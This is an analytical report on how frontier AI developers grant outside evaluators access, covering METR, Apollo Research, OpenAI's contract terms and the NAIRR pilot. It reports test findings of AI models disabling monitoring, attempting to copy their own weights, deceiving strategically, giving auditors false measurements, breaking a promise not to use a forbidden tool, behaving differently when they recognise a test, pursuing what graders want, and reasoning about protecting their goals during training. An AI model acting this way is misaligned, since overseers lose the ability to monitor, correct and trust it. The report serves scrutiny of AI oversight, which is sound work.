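METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down, but it expected more robust ones to become substantially more plausible within months.

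METR said its broad and deep access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. It was writing for its supporters, so it had a reason to present the pilot favourably. But the claim is plausible, because an agent's chance of getting away with sabotage depends partly on the company's monitoring, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

### What the companies could withhold

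None of the four companies could veto the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before the planned publication. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. METR had more independence here than in its tests of OpenAI's models, where OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

However, each company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR acknowledged that one could have done so for any reason. Suppose five companies had joined and one had learned from its private report that METR considered its monitoring useless. If that company had left, METR would have published a report on the other four, and readers would have got too favourable a picture of the industry.

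There is no evidence that any company withdrew silently, but a silent withdrawal would leave none. METR lists Amazon on its home page, alongside the four participants, as a company with which it has piloted risk assessments. Amazon's absence from the report doesn't show that it withdrew, because it may have taken part in a different pilot. Outsiders can't tell from the report which happened.

The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective. It acknowledged that several interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without any note. The report's opening statement that no other important information was missing therefore covers only what METR considered important to its conclusions. The missing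 details might have mattered to a reader with a different question, such as how often agents had misbehaved at Google.

METR also acknowledged its own restraint. Because it needed good working relationships with the companies, it offered the silent exit and challenged relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

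Leaving out a weak and marginal claim does little harm, and a careful author might have done so anyway. The lack of comparisons is a bigger loss, because officials can't tell from the report which of the four companies supervises its agents worst, and that company faces no particular embarrassment.

A reader commenting on METR's summary argued that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". The reader is right about access, though METR doesn't depend on the companies for money.

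The advocacy newsletter secureainow argued in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* that Congress should make outside evaluation mandatory. A law could stop companies from silently withdrawing from assessments, but legislators would still have to decide what a company may redact. METR wanted later assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

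### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has also let METR review the company's reports on the risks its models pose. In most of these reviews, METR judges whether Anthropic's argument is sound and does not carry out a full assessment of its own.

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later create. It argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published it in October 2025 with an internal review and one by METR.

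According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare the version the public would read with the full one. But METR had to assume on many points that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and it warned that the process would not work if a developer tried to game it.

In March 2026, METR published its second review, which covered Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR again received an unredacted version of the report, and listed that version and the five passages in it among its non-public evidence. METR agreed that the model's misaligned actions, meaning actions its developers did not intend, posed a very low but not negligible risk of catastrophe.

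METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly over the company's tests for misalignment. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed and suspected there was more. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer of an unreleased model would not have had that reassurance.

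In May 2026 METR reviewed a different argument, that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR was criticising the argument, and the risk could still have been very low.

METR published two versions of this review. METR (2026) explained that the updated version anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report. In that version, METR still judged the argument inadequate.

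### The review of October 2026

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low. The report also disclosed an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

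METR responded on 20 October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they could check its reasoning but did not inspect the company's systems themselves.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they thought so mainly because its models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and they gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Anthropic can't rely on this reason for long, because its later models may be capable enough.

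Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. If they are right, Anthropic could write a similar report about a much more dangerous model and again conclude that the risk was low.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside expert who read only the public report would probably have been too confident in the monitoring.

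Anthropic had the right to veto METR's harsh assessment and to redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that they had not changed any of their conclusions during Anthropic's publication review. METR's tests of OpenAI's models had never required OpenAI to decide whether to block a harsh assessment.

The review covered only one part of the August report. According to The Next Web, the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. Over 11 months, Anthropic had handled 133 million contractor chats without running the filters meant to stop its models from helping someone make a biological weapon. METR's later review of the report, published in November, dealt with automated research, so it did not address this failure either.

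### The exercise of August to October 2026

METR lists two past risk assessment exercises, dated February to March 2026 and August to October 2026. The first is the four-company pilot. The dates show that the second is a study of Anthropic alone, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. METR published its findings on 5 November.

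The exercise went deeper than the pilot into one question at one company and left out the other three companies. It was therefore not the repeat of the pilot that METR had tentatively planned for late 2026.

Partway through, on 15 October, Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access. Anthropic gave the six-member METR team company hardware and a place to work, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The team could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic could not veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

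Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Its solution was to show the information to evaluators and let them share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with the public. It also mentioned that it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it and its competitors pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic was partly fulfilling that pledge.

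During the exercise, METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and it interviewed researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reported that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask for or receive the unreleased models, so in that respect it had less access than in the pilot.

One of the most useful pieces of information was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. An outsider who tracks progress by launch dates will miss any model the company never sells, even if its staff use it to build the next one. The internal dates let METR include such models in its measurements.

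METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. If the score had been rising by 10 points a year and then began rising by 19, progress would be 1.9 times as fast. Brinsa gives these estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
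|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the scores | 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same scores under other assumptions about how hard the tasks were | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The judgement of most of the METR team, using all the evidence | About 2 times on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

The scores alone can't show that AI caused the change. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but thought that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was the main reason. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026, while Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

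The exercise also showed that Anthropic had been more confident in public than in private. The public version of the August report acknowledged that AI had sped up progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

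This small difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI's effect on research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. Readers of the public report alone could not have known how close Anthropic's own figures were to two.

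### The missing evidence

Despite Anthropic's heavy redactions, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, METR reported the company's explanation without endorsing it.

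Six weeks earlier, Cotra had argued that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, since they rarely share such details privately. Scientists with no stake in the industry could join the debate about safety standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepted that some redactions are unavoidable, and cited METR's investigation of how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face as a report that gave readers most of what they needed to form their own view.

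Cotra's first argument is weaker when applied to the evidence that Anthropic removed. If a company publishes a better way to monitor its agents, competitors can copy it and become safer, but if they copy how its researchers doubled their speed, the risks that METR studies may arrive sooner. Anthropic's explanation is therefore reasonable, although the redactions also protect its commercial lead.

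Her third argument applies fully. Members of METR's team disagreed about how to interpret what they saw, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. Without that evidence, an outside scientist can't tell whether METR chose the best one. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without showing the evidence to Anthropic's competitors.

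## Apollo Research and other contracted evaluators

Apollo Research, founded in 2023, studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers bring Apollo in to look for signs of this in new models. Unlike METR, which refuses payment from the companies whose models it tests, Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It wants testing to become an established industry and thinks evaluators should be fairly paid.

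METR could lose access by displeasing a developer, but Apollo could lose income as well.

### Who hires Apollo

Apollo Research reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute, one of its early customers, contracted it to develop tests for deception, and that it also looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's fine-tuning service before launch. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its charity sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, it is also building a security tool that monitors AI agents.

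Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments that contributed to developers' safety reports between August 2024 and July 2026. Twelve were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Apollo says it ran evaluations for "all major labs" in 2025 but lists none for Google or xAI, so some of its work has probably stayed private. The list doesn't give fees or test lengths. Apollo published its payment policy only in November 2025, so outsiders can't tell which of the earlier assessments it charged for.

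Developers usually publish a summary of Apollo's findings, and Apollo sometimes publishes more. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3, but would sometimes give auditors false measurements or break an explicit promise not to use a forbidden tool. Apollo also limits disclosure itself. It gives every new project its highest level of confidentiality, and staff must justify lowering it.

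### o1, December 2024

Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. In a typical scenario, Apollo gave a model a goal, strongly encouraged it to pursue that goal, and let it discover that its developers' plans conflicted with the goal. Apollo then checked whether the model tried to disable its supervision, copy itself elsewhere or tamper with data, and whether it lied about this afterwards.

OpenAI's safety report on o1 gives some of the results. When o1 believed it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of attempts. When it found notes about its planned replacement, it tried to copy what it took to be its own weights in 2%. Apollo had designed these scenarios to provoke scheming, so the figures don't show how often o1 would scheme against an ordinary user. Apollo thought o1 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe because the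 model was not good enough at acting on its own, but Apollo had not designed the tests to measure that risk directly.

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and Apollo Research's findings appeared the same day. According to its *18-month update* (2024), Apollo published a paper with more results and fuller explanations alongside OpenAI's safety report. *TIME*, *The Times* and others covered the story.

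Despite the bad publicity, OpenAI went on to work with Apollo on a training method that greatly reduced scheming but did not eliminate it. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it had renewed the partnership.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. According to Anthropic's safety report on the model, Apollo advised against releasing that version, even for use inside the company.

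Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It attributed the behaviour to the model's excessive obedience to system prompts, since the prompts in Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal at any cost. It trained the model further to correct this, repeated some of Apollo's tests on the final version, and found that the model behaved much like other recent ones. Anthropic launched Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and included Apollo's advice in the safety report.

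Early access was valuable here because Anthropic still had time to change the model. But Apollo lists a test of only the early version, so the evidence that the fix worked comes from Anthropic. A second test by Apollo would have been a better check, especially since Anthropic repeated only part of the original test.

### Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026

In its next published test for Anthropic, of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Apollo found that the model often recognised when it was being tested (evaluation awareness), which made its good behaviour hard to interpret.

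Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. According to Anthropic's safety report, Apollo received one version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but thought it could learn little without designing substantial new experiments, which would have taken too long. Anthropic published this explanation and released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first received it.

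Apollo's refusal was more honest than reporting that it had found nothing alarming, which a less careful contractor might have done and many readers would have taken as good news. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the refusal. However, Anthropic launched without the evidence it had presumably sought from Apollo, when it could have delayed the launch to give Apollo more time.

Since then, Apollo has listed three more assessments of OpenAI models and one of a Meta model, but none of an Anthropic model. Anthropic may have had various reasons for this, including its growing work with METR.

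The later assessments mostly compare a new model with other models. In July 2026, for instance, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. A developer can use this result to decide whether a new model needs extra precautions. But if each model is slightly riskier than the last, a series of such comparisons could miss a large total increase in risk.

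### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

In November 2025 OpenAI divided its work with outside assessors into three types.

In an *independent evaluation*, the assessors use their own methods. OpenAI commissioned such evaluations of GPT-5, covering long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. It gave the assessors early versions of the model and some internal results. Biology and hacking specialists also got versions with fewer safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's raw chain of thought.

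In a *methodology review*, outsiders check OpenAI's own experiments. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights. It had fine-tuned gpt-oss to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it in biology or hacking. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such work, so reviewers spent several weeks examining the methods and results instead. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

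The third type is *expert probing*. OpenAI gave a panel of biologists and other specialists versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that would answer any request. The experts tested their own scenarios and scored how much each model would help a novice compared with an expert.

OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, and they need its approval to publish their findings. METR (2025) described how this approval worked for its review of gpt-oss. METR had mentioned differences between OpenAI's final paper and an earlier draft when explaining how OpenAI responded to one of METR's recommendations. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. The removal did not change METR's conclusions, but readers lost some of the evidence about whether the review had influenced OpenAI.

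The confidentiality rule in OpenAI's contract excerpts also covers early versions of a model, which assessors often test and the public may never get. If a contractor found that an early version lied constantly and OpenAI fixed the problem before launch, the finding could stay confidential even after the finished model went on sale, unless OpenAI approved its publication. Anthropic chose to reveal Apollo's warning about the early version of Opus 4, but a contractor bound by OpenAI's excerpted terms could not have revealed such a warning on its own.

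The same excerpts make the agreement's terms confidential, so a contractor would normally need permission to reveal its fee. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and individual contracts may differ.

### Specialists in hacking and biology

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, created the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can solve practical problems in virology experiments. OpenAI included the test in its outside evaluations of GPT-5.

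Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how well AI models can hack. In a survey response to the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3, including Pattern Labs and Apollo, had received early versions and the final launch candidates. Irregular also published its own report on GPT-5, which OpenAI reviewed before publication.

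Contractors that test hacking ability can measure it more easily than Apollo can measure what it tests for. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common hacking test, the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It either succeeds or fails, so the contractor has little room to interpret the result in a customer's favour. Apollo has to judge what a model was trying to do, and careful researchers could interpret the same record differently.

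But hacking tests can harm outsiders if something goes wrong. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that Irregular had been running capture-the-flag exercises that were supposed to be offline, but a setup mistake let the models reach the public internet. A developer choosing a contractor for these tests therefore has to consider how securely it can contain a model, as well as how well it can test one.

### Apollo's pilot inside OpenAI

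By September 2026, Apollo Research wanted a different kind of access. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued, much as METR had in January 2025, that testing a model's final version shortly before launch misses too much. Apollo cited the Hugging Face hack as something a final test could not have caught.

Apollo has a financial interest in this argument, because longer assignments could bring it more income. METR takes no fees, so it had no such interest.

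On 16 November OpenAI announced pilot projects with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine their own training or supervision, or that of their successors. They would study models in training, tests and internal use, and assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

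Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agreed to a six-week project on OpenAI's internal tests. Transluce takes no payment, so its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is a useful comparison. Mowshowitz quotes many of Apollo's terms.

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Apollo generally asks for a market rate | None, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
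| What OpenAI may ask to remove | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits on publication | Information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | How redactions and refusals to confirm information affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how refusals and redactions affected its conclusions |

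Transluce refused payment but still faces restrictions. OpenAI must also approve Transluce's staff, and Transluce can't publish anything about the internal models that outsiders know least about. It will, however, give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An evaluator that works inside a company probably has to accept many of the same limits whether or not it is paid.

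Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the scope of Apollo's pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen of OpenAI called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access it had intended to give, and said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision during discussions (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

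OpenAI had always described the pilot as having two stages, so Chen could reasonably argue that Apollo would get more access later. But OpenAI's promise for the first stage already included "selected public and unreleased models", in the plural, and Apollo got less than that if Meinke's description is accurate. Nightingale, a safety non-profit, concluded that the access was insufficient to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine.

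EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that before the dispute, Apollo had said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo evidently thought that limited access was better than none, and that it could explain the limits to the public. As of early December, Apollo and OpenAI were still talking.

### When the customer chooses the examiner

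When an AI developer chooses and pays its own evaluators, the public can reasonably worry that those who often find problems will lose work. Even without bribing anyone, the developer could stop hiring strict evaluators, which would give the others a reason to be lenient.

Apollo Research has rules against the more obvious conflicts of interest. It refuses fees that depend on an evaluation's result. Organisations it evaluates can pay it for contracted work, but it doesn't accept grants or investments from them. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on its evaluation. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

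These rules can't remove Apollo's interest in being hired again. Three-quarters of its listed assessments come from OpenAI, so losing that customer could hurt. Apollo has also helped OpenAI develop training against scheming, so it may now be judging models shaped by methods it worked on. Companies have more reason to buy Apollo's monitoring tool if they believe their AI agents are scheming, which could bias Apollo toward finding scheming but wouldn't necessarily cancel out the other pressures.

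An evaluator also has an unusually strong incentive to please a developer that might buy it. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers during its pilot. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work, and relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

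Defenders of paid evaluation can reply that a contractor's reputation is worth more than any one contract. A developer pays an outsider partly because other people will believe the result, and few would believe a firm that approved everything. Apollo's record supports this. It advised against releasing a version of Opus 4, declined to vouch for Opus 4.6 and publicly criticised OpenAI during a live project. In July 2026 it also published research with OpenAI finding that OpenAI's reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, increasingly led them to pursue whatever they thought their graders wanted.

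Reputation works best at keeping a contractor careful when the public can see its mistakes. If Apollo wrongly cleared a model of scheming, the error might stay hidden for years. Outsiders also judge Apollo by the findings that it and its customers chose to publish.

Disclosure can help readers take a conflict of interest into account. Epoch AI, a research group that also does paid work for AI companies, commits to disclosing all its research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Apollo's published conflict-of-interest rules include no such commitment. A contract like the one OpenAI excerpted could also prevent Apollo from revealing its fees without permission.

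Apollo says it will generally charge its customers until the field reaches a state where other arrangements may be promising. Testing frontier models takes skilled people whom developers would also like to hire, and a small evaluator can't work for nothing. But Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, has invited funding proposals from evaluators, including for-profit companies, and METR has raised enough to do without developers' money. METR is unusually well known, so a new evaluator might struggle to do the same.

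Listed companies also pay their own auditors, but the law requires the audit and regulators can punish a careless auditor. A developer that dislikes Apollo's work can stop buying it. Outside funding would solve only part of this problem, because the developer could still refuse access. Evaluators would have more protection if a regulator assigned them and set their fees.

### A model that needed no permission

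Apollo's study of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, avoided the problem of access. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Apollo reported that the model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Apollo warned that a model with bad goals could protect them in the same way.

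Apollo probably didn't need special permission to use GLM-5.3, whether it downloaded the weights or bought ordinary access. Anyone can now download the weights from the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai withheld them at launch because of the model's hacking ability and planned to release them about two weeks later. In the meantime, customers could use the model through a subscription or Z.ai's API.

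With downloaded weights, Apollo could study the model for as long as it liked and publish without a review by Z.ai. But an outsider working this way gets the model only after launch, too late to recommend holding it back. Z.ai also has no obligation to explain how it trained the model or to act on what Apollo found.

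## Contributions to the US national research resource (NAIRR)

Most university researchers who study AI have no contract with a developer, and many can't afford the computing they need. The US government set up the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) to help them. It pools computing, data and AI models from federal agencies, companies and non-profits, and researchers apply for a share. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds academic research, runs it and so decides which outsiders benefit, although the companies have some say.

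Congress called for a study of the NAIRR in 2020, and a task force published its plan in January 2023. That October, an executive order from President Biden gave NSF 90 days to start a pilot. NSF launched it on 24 January 2024 with 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and philanthropies, according to NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*.

### How an application works

The main route for research projects has five steps, as described by Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*:

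1. The applicant submits a proposal of up to three pages, which explains the research, calculates how much computing or credit it needs and shows that the team can start at once.
2. At least two reviewers assess the proposal in a roughly monthly round.
3. A committee matches the successful proposals to resources. Every provider has a representative on it, and the committee can change the amount or offer a different resource.
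4. NAIRR notifies the winners within three months, and the provider sets up their access over the next one to three weeks.
5. The team finishes within 12 months, reports on its progress and makes its results openly available.

Researchers who only want to try something out can request one resource for up to three months and get an answer within two weeks. Applicants must work at an eligible US-based organisation, but most resources don't require US citizenship. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets no upper limit on how much computing a team can request. NAIRR doesn't pay for the research itself, so a team needs another source of money for salaries.

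A company gives up some control by contributing through NAIRR. In excerpts from its contracts with private testers, OpenAI requires them to get its approval before publishing, whereas NAIRR expects every team to publish. But the companies can see who wants their resources and why. Applicants who request only government-funded resources can ask NAIRR to hide their requests from the other partners, but a researcher who wants OpenAI's credits to study how its models fail can't. Dahan and colleagues don't specify whether a company's representative can turn a project down.

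### What the companies pledged

NSF lists what each partner committed during the pilot. The main AI developers and NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips they use, pledged the following:

| Company | Pledge |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts; up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts for historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions; help with digitising datasets |
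| Anthropic | API access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change, plus training materials |
| Meta | Collaboration with researchers studying its Llama models |
| Google | Licences for its Colab notebooks, which run code in a web browser; resources from its Kaggle and Data Commons data platforms; help with competitions and red-teaming |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud service, with access to models that include OpenAI's |
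| Amazon | Cloud credits for at least 20 research projects |
| NVIDIA | $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud |

NVIDIA's pledge was worth 24 times as much as OpenAI's two credit pledges, which totaled $1.25 million. UIDP, a group that promotes partnerships between universities and companies, put private contributions to the pilot at $80 million a year. By that figure, OpenAI's pledges were worth less than 2% of one year's private contributions.

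The pledge is large compared with OpenAI's own credit programme, which gives each researcher at most $1,000, according to terms reproduced by the funding directory Granted AI. One million dollars would pay for 1,000 grants of that size. But NAIRR applicants could ask for much more. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) showed applicants a sample request that they rated "excellent", in which an online data service asked for $16,000 of GPT-4o credits for one year. At that size, $1 million would cover only 62 projects.

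How much research $1,000 can support depends on the method. The sample request listed GPT-4o's price as $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, $1,000 pays for 100,000 exchanges in which the question and the answer are each 500 tokens, or very roughly 375 words, which is plenty for many studies of how a chatbot answers questions. But METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task. An academic who tested AI agents in the same way, at GPT-4o's prices, would use up $1,000 in two to six attempts of that length.

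The companies presented their pledges as a way of widening access to AI research. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the pledges would open doors "for a diverse range of talents and ideas". Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, offered the company's experience "as an AI safety and research company". The heads of global affairs at Google and Meta also commented, as did Microsoft's chief scientist and NVIDIA's chief executive. Policy staff may have led the work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but they are also the obvious people to quote in a government press release.

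### Where the resources went

In its first call for proposals, NAIRR offered government-funded computing and emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) reported more than 150 requests. Reviewers approved of 50 projects, but NAIRR did not have enough resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. The 35 projects that went ahead included work on language model safety and security, according to NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. None of them used the resources pledged by OpenAI or Anthropic, because applicants could not request those until the second call, in May 2024.

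By the end of March 2025, agencies had supported 266 projects and industry 172, with some counted in both groups. Antypas (2025) also reported in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* that 80% of the partners' resources were in use. Neither her figures nor NSF's later summaries separate model credits from cloud computing. NAIRR's website names each project and the resources it received, but NSF has not published a total for the model credits it awarded. The public therefore can't tell from these summaries how much of OpenAI's $1 million researchers used, or how much paid for safety research.

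The best-documented uses of company resources had little to do with safety. Researchers at the University of Michigan used OpenAI's models and NVIDIA's and Microsoft's clouds to look for better energy-storage materials, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. Microsoft supported projects on AI for chip design. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that builds open models, used Azure credits for its OLMo 2 models, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) acknowledges.

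NAIRR supported safety research, but the clearest examples depended on computing. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR's high-performance computers to test whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code into otherwise normal-looking programs, and found that such attacks were a real risk. Northeastern University is using a supercomputer to build a service that lets researchers examine what happens inside large language models. NSF doesn't mention credits from OpenAI or Anthropic in either case, though other safety researchers may have used them in work NSF didn't feature.

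In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the NVIDIA, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause" and OpenAI and Anthropic as still available, without giving a reason. In 2024 ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a page from the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, had warned that resources might become unavailable as NAIRR committed them to projects. If that is why the clouds were paused, researchers used up these clouds before they used up the model credits. But OpenAI or Anthropic could also have added more credits.

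### Depth of access

None of the pledges included unreleased models, models with reduced safeguards or the raw chain of thought. OpenAI did offer "next-generation AI technology", but only to help digitise and organise large datasets. Google's offer to help with red-teaming came closest to outside testing, although NSF's description doesn't specify the models or how much access testers would get.

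The credits from OpenAI and Anthropic gave researchers roughly what any paying customer could buy. This is less access than AL1, the lowest level on the scale that Charnock and colleagues proposed, because AL1 includes versions with reduced safeguards. Llama allowed much deeper access because Meta lets people download the weights. Researchers didn't need NAIRR for that, but they lacked a computer big enough to run the largest models.

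In August 2025 NAIRR added "Deep Partnerships", which OpenMined's *Two Years In* describes as "sustained, hands-on collaboration" between a provider and a research team. A developer could in principle use such a partnership to offer more than ordinary access, but OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, was writing about its own projects on sensitive data.

NAIRR would be poorly suited to sharing unreleased models. It told applicants in its first call to leave out proprietary information because staff from several organisations would read their proposals. It also publishes a description of each project and expects open results. A company that wanted to keep a new model secret would do better giving it to a few testers under a confidentiality agreement, as OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do with the US AI Safety Institute seven months after NAIRR's launch.

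### From pilot to permanent operation

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026), but NSF kept it going and looked for an organisation to run a permanent version. On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won the job, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. By the time of the announcement, NAIRR had supported more than 800 research projects. NSF will pay $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). The centre will run the website, coordinate providers and train users.

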